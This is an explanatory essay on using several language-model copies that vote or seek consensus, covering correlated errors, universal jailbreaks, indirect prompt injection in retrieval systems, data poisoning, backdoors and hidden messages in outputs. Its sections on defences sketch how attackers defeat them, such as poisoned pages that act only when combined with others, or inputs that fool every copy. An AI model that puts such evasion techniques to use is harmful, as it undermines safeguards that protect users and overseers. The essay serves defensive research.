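Collecting votes before the agents talk stops one agent from persuading the others, but a single input can still mislead them all. Suppose a company uses three copies of one language model to check invoices, and pays an invoice if at least two copies approve it. A fraudster sends an invoice whose wording tends to make the model approve, and all three copies read it.

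### The argument for copies

The argument that three copies are safer than one has three premises:

1. Each copy rarely fails.
2. The copies fail independently.
3. A majority vote overrules the copies that fail.

If each of three copies approves 1% of fraudulent invoices and the failures are independent, a majority approves only about 0.03% of fraudulent invoices. With more copies, that percentage is even lower.

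The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* traces this kind of reasoning to the Marquis de Condorcet, who considered juries voting on a yes-or-no question in 1785. If each juror is more likely to be right than wrong and the jurors err independently, a large enough jury is almost always right. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the two premises, juror competence and juror independence, are in fundamental tension. The same tension affects AI copies, because "each copy fails 1% of the time" can mean two things.

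### Chance over samples and chance over inputs

A language model's output is partly random, so a copy may approve an invoice on one run and reject it on the next. Let p(x) be the probability that a copy fails on a particular input x. A test on many ordinary inputs measures the average of p(x).

An average failure rate of 1% could mean that the model has a 1% chance of failing on each fraudulent invoice, in which case a vote of three lowers the failure rate to 0.03%. It could also mean that the model always fails on one fraudulent invoice in 100 and never on the rest, in which case a vote of three, or even 300, still fails on 1% of them. A test that runs each invoice once can't distinguish these cases.

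For a fixed invoice x, the copies fail independently if they make separate random choices and don't communicate. But the first premise, that each copy rarely fails, then requires p(x), the probability of failure on that invoice, to be low, and a low average doesn't guarantee this. Averaged over all invoices, the first premise is true, but the second, that the copies fail independently, is usually false because some invoices are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee's model of separately written programs has the same property.

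On a fixed input, a majority vote of three copies fails with probability 3p² − 2p³. The table compares this with the failure probabilities of a single copy and a vote of nine.

| One copy | Three copies | Nine copies |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.028 | 0.0009 |
| 0.4 | 0.352 | 0.267 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.6 | 0.648 | 0.733 |
| 0.9 | 0.972 | 0.9991 |

Voting makes the group more reliable than a single copy when p(x) is below one half and less reliable when it is above. As the number of copies grows, the group's failure rate approaches the proportion of inputs with p(x) above one half. An attacker needs only one such input, so the proportion may not matter to them.

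A Byzantine-tolerant protocol doesn't protect identical AI copies from an input that is likely to make each of them fail. With four copies, the protocol tolerates only one failure. If each copy independently has a 0.9 chance of failing on an input, the chance that no more than one fails is about 0.4%. If the model always chooses the most likely word, each copy's chance of failing on a given input is close to 0 or 1. A bad input then defeats every copy, like a "query of death" that crashes every server that processes it.

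### Reliability amplification and security amplification

In 2016, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described these as two separate problems. He wanted to build a capable AI system out of many copies of a weaker one, but combining copies can combine their errors. If a job needs ten copies and each has a 1% chance of ruining it, the job fails almost 10% of the time.

Reliability amplification turns a system that fails with a small probability into one that fails much less often. Security amplification makes it harder to find bad inputs, which are inputs on which the system is unacceptably likely to fail. Christiano preferred to measure how hard bad inputs are to find rather than how common they are, because an input that nobody can find is unlikely to cause harm.

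Christiano proposed amplifying reliability by having three copies discuss a decision, each suggest an action, and vote on which suggestions they approve of. If each copy turns bad with a small probability ε, at least two turn bad with a probability of about 3ε², so at best the group's failure probability falls from ε to a multiple of ε². Christiano thought it would more likely fall only by a constant factor, because good copies won't always recognise a bad proposal.

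This calculation assumes that each copy fails independently of the others and of the input, but a bad input raises the failure probability of all the copies at once. If that probability rises to 0.9, the formula that turned 0.1 into 0.028 gives 0.972, so a method that amplifies reliability can make a bad input more effective. Christiano expected the two problems to need different solutions.

Tests of commercial models show that the difficulty of finding a bad input can vary widely. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how long experts take to find a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to comply with many kinds of request it should refuse. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, one took about 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as the other.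 But AISI found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested.

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood tests by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2026, while Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke at an estimated cost of under $300. Running three copies of a model would hardly raise the cost of an attack, because an input that reliably defeats one copy also defeats a majority.

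### What random sampling buys

Voting does protect against inputs that work only occasionally. If an invoice has a 0.1 chance of fooling one copy, a fraudster who keeps resubmitting it needs ten attempts on average. The average rises to about 36 attempts against a vote of three copies and more than 1,100 against a vote of nine. This gives the company more time to notice the resubmissions, so the fraudster has to find wording that works more than half the time.

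The benefit depends on how many inputs have a low but non-zero p(x). *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) measured the effect of voting on each of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, using 64 answers per question from each of two small models. Voting raised average accuracy from 34.2% to 36.9% for one model and from 27.3% to 31.3% for the other. But it lowered the chance of a correct answer on 56.6% of questions for the first model and 65.7% for the second.

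The averages still rose because some questions gained as much as 66 or 70 percentage points, while the largest loss was 47. These models got most of the questions wrong, so the test was especially unfavourable to voting. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) similarly found that voting helped on easy questions but made no difference or did harm on hard ones.

Stronger models make fewer mistakes but tend to repeat them. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), models answered each question from the US law school admission test five times. The leading models gave the same answer all five times on 89% to 97% of questions, and when they were wrong, they typically gave the same wrong answer every time. Voting corrected GPT-5's first answer on only 18 of 1,037 questions.

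Voting can reduce a strong model's average score. *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026) found that a vote among three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4% on questions about videos, while a single ordinary run scored 78.5%. Two or three runs often misread a scene in the same way.

Reasoning before answering is one reason errors coincide. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights the same. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match with reasoning on. For the larger model on one mathematics test, the probability rose from 30% to 49%.

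This makes voting less effective when a question has many possible answers. If wrong answers are scattered, the correct one can win with less than half the votes, but it loses if the wrong answers coincide. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer will try to make them coincide.

However, reasoning also reduced the proportion of questions that the models got wrong more than half the time, from an average of 37% to 14%, which left fewer questions on which voting could backfire. These were ordinary exam questions, so the result doesn't show how hard it would be for an attacker to write one that the models usually get wrong.

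### Many good answers and unequal members

Voting on an invoice is simple because there are only two possible answers. Christiano pointed out that many tasks have several good answers, and that the good copies must be able to agree on one.

In Christiano's example, each copy picks at random from 99 good answers and one bad one, so a single copy gives the bad answer 1% of the time. If copies with good answers can't recognise that other good answers are also good, voting can't separate the good answers from the bad one, and the failure rate can't fall below 1%.

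Long tasks make agreement harder. Three copies may each have a sound plan, but choosing one copy's first step commits the group to a plan that only that copy understands. If that copy later fails, the other two can't take over. Christiano concluded that the copies need to develop a shared plan that any of them could continue.

A second condition is that no bad member is much more capable than the others. Two people deliberating with a malicious superintelligence would probably lose control of the outcome, even though they are the majority. The superintelligence could propose an action whose harm they couldn't foresee. Even if it could only break ties between the two people's proposals, it could favour one with a flaw they had missed. Identical copies meet this condition because they are equally capable, but a group of different models may not.

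### Do different models make different mistakes?

Knight and Leveson found that programs from separate teams often failed on the same inputs. Language models from different companies also share many mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) covers more than 350 models, using results from two public leaderboards and a test of rating job applicants. The researchers counted how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong.

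On one leaderboard, with 71 models and four options per question, when two models both answered a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random picks among the three wrong options would have matched a third of the time. On the other leaderboard, with 349 models and mostly ten options, the rate was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both missed.

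Models from the same company or with the same basic design had more errors in common. More accurate models also shared more errors, even when their companies and designs differed. Replacing weak models with strong ones therefore reduces the number of errors but may leave the remaining errors more alike.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, estimated how many independent votes a mixed panel provides. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as correct if it matched the majority view of 100 people. With k judges whose errors have an average correlation of r, the effective number of votes is

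k / (1 + (k − 1)r).

A correlation of 0 means the judges' errors are unrelated, and 1 means the judges always fail together. The measured average was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise this above 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, barely more than its best member at 71.8%. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, though fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. A Byzantine-tolerant group of nine can withstand at most two faulty members, so it would have failed on those 51 items.

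### Independent compared with what?

Measurements of shared error depend on what a researcher expects from independent models. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to estimate probabilities for 568 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. The models' errors, calculated as the probability minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), had an average correlation of 0.77, and Spiro concluded that the three models behaved like a "single oracle with noise". Spiro cites earlier research that puts the typical correlation for human forecasters at 0.1 to 0.3.

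But two forecasters' errors on the same question both depend on its outcome, so the errors correlate even if the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose half the outcomes are yes, and two people choose probabilities at random between 0 and 1 without reading the questions. The outcomes have a variance of 1/4, and each person's guesses have a variance of 1/12, so the correlation between their errors is (1/4) / (1/4 + 1/12), or 0.75. A correlation of 0.77 is therefore weak evidence that the models forecast alike. Stronger evidence is that all three overestimated the chance of a yes, by an average of 7 to 14 percentage points.

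*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) raises a broader objection. Monoculture here means that models agree more than they would if they were independent. The paper uses the same two leaderboards as Kim and colleagues but also accounts for how hard each question was, estimated from how many models got it wrong. With this adjustment, most of the excess correlation disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative.

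The result also depended on which models Jo and colleagues included. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the models appeared uncorrelated, because the analysis treated any mistake that all the models made as a sign that the question was hard. The correlation reappeared when they added other companies' models. They also proved that, for any pattern of agreement, a sufficiently detailed baseline can make the models look independent.

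Kohli also allowed for difficulty, but measured it by how much people disagreed about an item. This disagreement explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% when the items were divided more finely. Most of the items on which the models failed together were therefore not ones that people found especially ambiguous.

The objection weakens claims about why models fail together, but it doesn't make a vote safer. If three models approve the same fraudulent invoice, the company loses the money whether the invoice was intrinsically hard to judge or the models learned to make the same error. The cause matters when choosing a remedy, because models with different training may help if the problem is a shared learned error, but will help less if the invoice would mislead almost any model.

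Careful selection of models can reduce the overlap in their mistakes. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) used the outputs of 38 models to estimate how differently they produce their answers. Groups chosen for this kind of diversity gave the same wrong answer less often than other equally capable groups, and their majority votes were more accurate. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) adds that designers need to measure the overlap again whenever a model changes, since an update can alter which mistakes the models share.

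### How far attacks carry across models

Shared errors on exam questions don't show whether an input written to deceive one model will deceive another. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse a public competition in which more than 400 people tried to make AI agents follow malicious instructions hidden in material such as emails and web pages. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that participants found at least one successful attack against each of the 13 models tested.

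Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that attacks that worked on more robust models often worked on less robust ones, but the reverse was rare. Attacks that worked on the most robust model succeeded against the others 44% to 81% of the time.

A mixed group can therefore outvote many attacks that work only on its weakest member, but a group of copies of that member can't. The mixed group offers less protection against an attacker who can defeat its strongest member. Suppose four different models form a group that tolerates one fault, and an attack that defeats the strongest has an independent 44% chance of defeating each of the others. The attack then has an 82% chance of defeating at least two models, more than the group can tolerate.

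An attacker may not need to defeat the strongest model. If the four models that FAR.AI tested formed such a group, an input that worked on both models that cost under $300 to break would be enough to exceed the fault bound. Adding weaker models for diversity could therefore make the group easier to attack than its strongest member alone.

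## Different inputs for each copy, and abstaining on disagreement

A fraudulent invoice can defeat three identical copies at once because all three read it. If the attacker's text reached only some of the copies, a fault bound could hold again. Designers have tried to achieve this by giving each copy a different part of the input, or by randomly altering the input before each copy reads it. The system can also abstain when the copies disagree.

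### One document per copy

Many AI systems look up documents before they answer, which is called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). For example, a search assistant may give a model ten web pages along with the user's question. If the model reads all ten together, a single page with a false claim or hidden instruction can change the answer.

Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, proposed a system called RobustRAG. In its simplest form, the model answers the question ten times, reading a different page each time, and the system combines the ten answers. A poisoned page can corrupt only the answer based on that page. If an attacker controls f of the k pages, they cannot influence the other k − f answers.

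Suppose the question is multiple-choice and the option with the most votes wins. At worst, all f poisoned pages add votes to the runner-up, so the winner among the k − f clean answers is safe if it leads by more than f votes. With ten pages, one of them poisoned, the nine clean answers might split 5–3–1. The lead is two, so the attacker can't change the result. If they split 5–4 instead, the attacker can force a tie.

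An attacker who can edit a page that supports the winner does more damage, because each edit can move a vote from the winner to the runner-up. The lead among all k original votes must then be more than 2f. A 7–3 vote withstands one edited page but not two, which could make it 5–5.

If all the clean answers agree, they outnumber the poisoned ones when k − f > f, or k ≥ 2f + 1, where k is the number of pages and f is the number that are poisoned. The same bound applies to replicas that vote on outputs. With ten pages, up to four can be poisoned.

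Xiang and colleagues tested two models on 100 multiple-choice questions, each with ten pages. Without an attack, the models answered 81% and 78% correctly. For 71% and 69% of the questions, the researchers could prove that the answer would stay correct whatever an attacker wrote on one page, even if the attacker knew the whole design. They could not guarantee a correct answer to any question when the attacker could poison five of the ten pages.

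### Questions that need more than one page

Voting is harder when answers are free text, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" don't match. One version of RobustRAG counts each keyword at most once per answer, then asks the model to write a final answer from the frequent keywords. For short free-text answers, the guaranteed accuracy fell to between 26% and 38%.

Reading pages separately also fails when the answer combines facts from several pages. Each copy could read a group of pages instead, but this leaves fewer votes. Ten pages in groups of up to three make only four groups, so one poisoned page controls a quarter of the votes.

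*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses overlapping groups, formed by taking every possible combination of n pages. It represents each combination as a vector and picks one from the smallest region that contains more than half of them. This works only if most combinations contain no poisoned pages. Ten pages form 45 pairs, of which 28 are clean if two pages are poisoned, but only 21 if three are. With ten pages, the method can therefore tolerate four poisoned pages if it considers each page separately, two if it uses pairs, and one if it uses groups of three. On one dataset with 20% of the pages poisoned, it answered 71% of questions correctly and gave the attacker's answer to 1%.

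*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) uses separate answers only to decide which pages to trust. A second model checks every pair of answers for contradictions, and the system finds the largest set of pages whose answers don't contradict each other. If two sets are equally large, it prefers the one with higher-ranked pages. The main model then reads the chosen pages together.

This preserves more information for long answers. In one test, GPT-4o-mini wrote biographies from ten pages, and another model scored them out of 100. With a malicious instruction in the lowest-ranked page, ReliabilityRAG scored 79, RobustRAG 61 and an undefended system 10.

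The proof for ReliabilityRAG assumes that at most a fifth of the pages are poisoned, that there are many pages, and that the second model rarely misses a contradiction. Shen and colleagues argue that an attacker who wants a particular answer must contradict the honest pages. But the last step puts the chosen pages back into one prompt, so an attacker could write a page that gives a harmless answer when read alone and contains an instruction that takes effect only when other pages are present.

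All these methods depend on how many pages are poisoned, not how many attackers there are, and one attacker can publish many pages. Quan, Gao and colleagues (2026) warn in *RAGSentinel* that attackers can write several false documents that support one another, but their filter still requires that fewer than half of the retrieved documents be poisoned. Shen and colleagues consider a small number of poisoned pages realistic for web search, because search companies have spent more than two decades making it hard to push pages to the top of the results. That reasoning doesn't apply to a company whose document store accepts files from anyone.

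### Separate training data

An attacker can also poison the examples a model learns from. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, divide the training data into k parts, train a separate classifier on each, and let the classifiers vote. Each example is assigned to a part based only on its own content, so adding poisoned examples can't change which parts the clean ones go to.

Inserting or deleting one training example changes one part of the training data, and therefore at most one vote. Suppose 70 of 100 classifiers classify a picture as "stop sign" and 20 as "speed limit". Each inserted or deleted example can reduce the 50-vote lead by at most two, so 24 such changes can't alter the result.

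The drawback is that each classifier learns from only a small share of the data. On handwritten digits, Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted images. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, they could guarantee it against nine.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) extended the method to language models. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 examples equally among 500 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its share to call the right software tool. For the median test request, an attacker would have to change at least 249 examples to make the group issue a different valid call. The group chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model without this training. Running the copies one after another on a single processor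 took 150 seconds per request instead of 0.3, though running them in parallel would remove most of the delay.

The guarantee covers only the 50,000 examples. All 500 copies started from the same base model, so they could all share a flaw from its original training.

Training each model on separate data can help even without an attacker. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (Cohen, Kleinberg and Reingold, 2026) analyses how often several models all misjudge the same input. Suppose a model trained on a fresh sample of data has a 20% chance of misjudging a particular invoice. Three models trained on separate samples then have a 0.2³, or 0.8%, chance of all misjudging it. Training three times on one sample helps little if the sample is the problem, for example because it contains no invoices of that kind. Each model needs a full sample, because dividing one sample into three would make each model less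 accurate.

This calculation applies to an invoice chosen before training. Once the models exist, an attacker who can test them can search for an invoice that fools all three.

### Text that every copy must read

The general condition for partitioning, stated in *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026), is that poisoning any one item can affect only one part. An instruction that every copy needs doesn't meet this condition. In RobustRAG, each of the ten calls contains a different page but the same question and instructions, so a malicious question reaches all ten. Ghitu and Wicker likewise say that their method doesn't address attacks through the prompt.

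The company that checks invoices could give one copy the invoice, another the purchase order and a third the delivery record. A fraudster who can write only the invoice could then send a full document to only one copy. The other two still need information from the invoice, but ordinary software could pass them just the amount and the supplier's number, which leaves little room for persuasive wording. The company can't split the evidence this way if the invoice is all it has.

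Christiano proposed dividing the instruction itself among the copies to achieve security amplification. In his scheme, called meta-execution, no copy reads the whole input. Each copy handles a small fragment and answers questions about it from other copies, which build up the meaning from those answers. Suppose a model fails whenever it reads the phrase "not playing solitaire". If three copies each see one of the words, none reads the phrase, and the attacker has to make the copies produce it themselves. The scheme is less clearly useful against a misleading argument, because some copies still have to judge whether its steps follow. Christiano's largest doubt was whether meta-execution could work at all, and he later added that it cannot work on its own.

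### Random changes to the prompt

Even if every copy must read the same request, a designer can vary its wording. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of six jailbreak defences, describes how SmoothLLM (2023) does this. SmoothLLM makes several copies of the prompt, changes random characters in each, and runs the model on all of them. A classifier then labels each response as jailbroken or not, and the system returns a response that matches the majority label. Like N-variant systems, SmoothLLM runs variants that one attack should not be able to subvert together, but it relies on chance rather than a construction that rules out such an attack.

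Voting helps only against failures that happen less than half the time, so the random changes must first bring the attack's success rate below half. Suppose an attack works on 90% of runs, but random typos cut that to 20% of copies. A vote among nine copies then lowers its success rate to about 2%.

The method works well against GCG, an attack that searches by computer for a string of odd-looking text to add to a harmful request. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that SmoothLLM reduced GCG's success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM's developers also ran GCG directly against the defended model, but these attacks were no stronger than those designed for an undefended one.

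That test used only one type of attack, and GCG's strings are unusually fragile. SmoothLLM's mathematical guarantee assumes that changing a limited number of characters makes the attack fail. A persuasive story usually still makes sense with a few typos, so an attack written in ordinary language may not meet this assumption.

Another defence in the audit, Semantic Smoothing, paraphrases or summarises each copy instead. This may remove wording that an attack depends on, but a rewrite that preserves the meaning can also preserve a misleading argument. The rewriting model must also read the original text, so an attacker can target that model.

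An adaptive attacker, who knows the defence and designs the attack around it, is the stricter test. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) makes this point but tests only one adaptive attack, PAIR, in which one language model repeatedly rewrites a request until another complies. The paper explains that attacks that rely on the model's gradients can't be adapted to its defence. Resisting one adaptive attack is weak evidence that a defence will resist the next, and Xiang and colleagues note that stronger attacks have overturned many such claims. Random changes make an adaptive attacker's search harder, but the attacker can still succeed by finding a prompt that works on most of the altered copies.

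### Consensus sampling

A group can also abstain when its members disagree. This is simple for a yes-or-no decision, but two good models will almost never write the same essay or program. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) therefore compares how likely each model is to produce a given output.

They were concerned with harm that nobody can find by inspecting the output, such as a secret message hidden in an ordinary-looking image. The designer has k models and assumes that at least s of them are safe, without knowing which. The algorithm works as follows:

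1. **Propose.** Pick one of the k models at random and have it generate an output y.
2. **Compare.** Calculate the probability that each of the k models would have generated y.
3. **Accept or reject.** Return y with a probability equal to the mean of the s smallest of these values divided by the mean of all k.
4. **Repeat or abstain.** After a rejection, start again. After R rejections, give no answer.

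An output that only a few models would produce has low values among its s smallest, so the algorithm usually rejects it.

Suppose k = 3 and s = 2. Models 1 and 2 each output a or b with equal probability, and model 3 always outputs c.

| Output | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Mean of two smallest | Mean of all three | Chance of acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
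| b | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/3 | 3/4 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 | 0 |

The algorithm never accepts c. In each round, it returns a with probability 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, returns b with the same probability, and rejects the proposal half the time. The chance of abstaining after R rounds is therefore 0.5^R, or about 3% for five rounds.

If all three models always give c, every value in c's row is 1 and the algorithm always returns c. If only models 2 and 3 give c, the assumption of two safe models is false, and the algorithm can return only c.

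Kalai and colleagues proved that the chance of returning an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the safest s models. If each of those models has a one-in-a-million chance of producing an unsafe output and R is 10, the chance is at most one in 100,000, however the other models behave. The bound holds for any set of unsafe outputs, so nobody has to define "unsafe" in advance.

The proof is short. The chance of proposing y in a given round is the mean of all k values, which cancels the denominator in step 3. The chance of returning y in that round is therefore the mean of its s smallest values. This mean can't exceed the mean over any s models, including the safest s. Summing over all unsafe outputs and all R rounds gives the bound.

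In a small test, Kalai and colleagues used three sources of images for 30 prompts. Two were the same ordinary image model, and the third used that model to hide a 20-digit card number in every picture. Consensus sampling never returned a picture with a hidden number, whereas choosing a source at random would do so a third of the time. It abstained on 37% of prompts with one round and on none with four, close to the 50% and 6% that the formula predicts. The researchers call this a sanity check. The two safe sources were identical, which made agreement easy, and the third was not designed to imitate them.

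### Better against backdoors than jailbreaks

Kalai and colleagues expect their method to be more useful against backdoors than against jailbreaks. A backdoor is hidden behaviour, planted in a model, that a particular input triggers. To defeat the algorithm, an attacker would have to plant the same backdoor in more than k − s models. A universal jailbreak can work on many models without access to their training, so one prompt may make all the safe models unsafe at once.

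The method doesn't help when the copies are identical, because they all assign the same probability to any output. The two means in step 3 are then equal, so the algorithm always accepts the first proposal.

Different models have the opposite problem, because their outputs may overlap too little. If the two safe models never share an output with each other or with the third model, the algorithm in the example always abstains. Kalai and colleagues cite experiments in which even language models trained by the same method had little overlap. Small differences in style add up over a long text. The researchers expect the method to work better for short, constrained answers, such as a decision or a chemical formula. They also suggest having large models give short hints to a small, trusted model that writes the final answer, which would make the final outputs more alike.

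*Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) presents Reliable Consensus Sampling, an algorithm meant to eliminate abstention. The algorithm stores the outputs it rejects. If all R rounds fail, it takes up to s of the outputs that came closest to acceptance and returns the one whose k − s highest probabilities have the largest sum. In the paper's experiments, it was safer and more useful than the original consensus sampling and took about as long.

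The new algorithm always answers, but its answer may be unsafe, because after R failed rounds it returns an output it has already rejected. In the three-model example with two rounds, the original algorithm abstains 25% of the time and never returns c. The new one returns c about 22% of the time, because c scores highest among the rejected outputs unless both rounds proposed a or b. Raising R reduces the part of the paper's risk bound that covers this danger, but it also increases the other part, which is R times the mean risk of the safe models.
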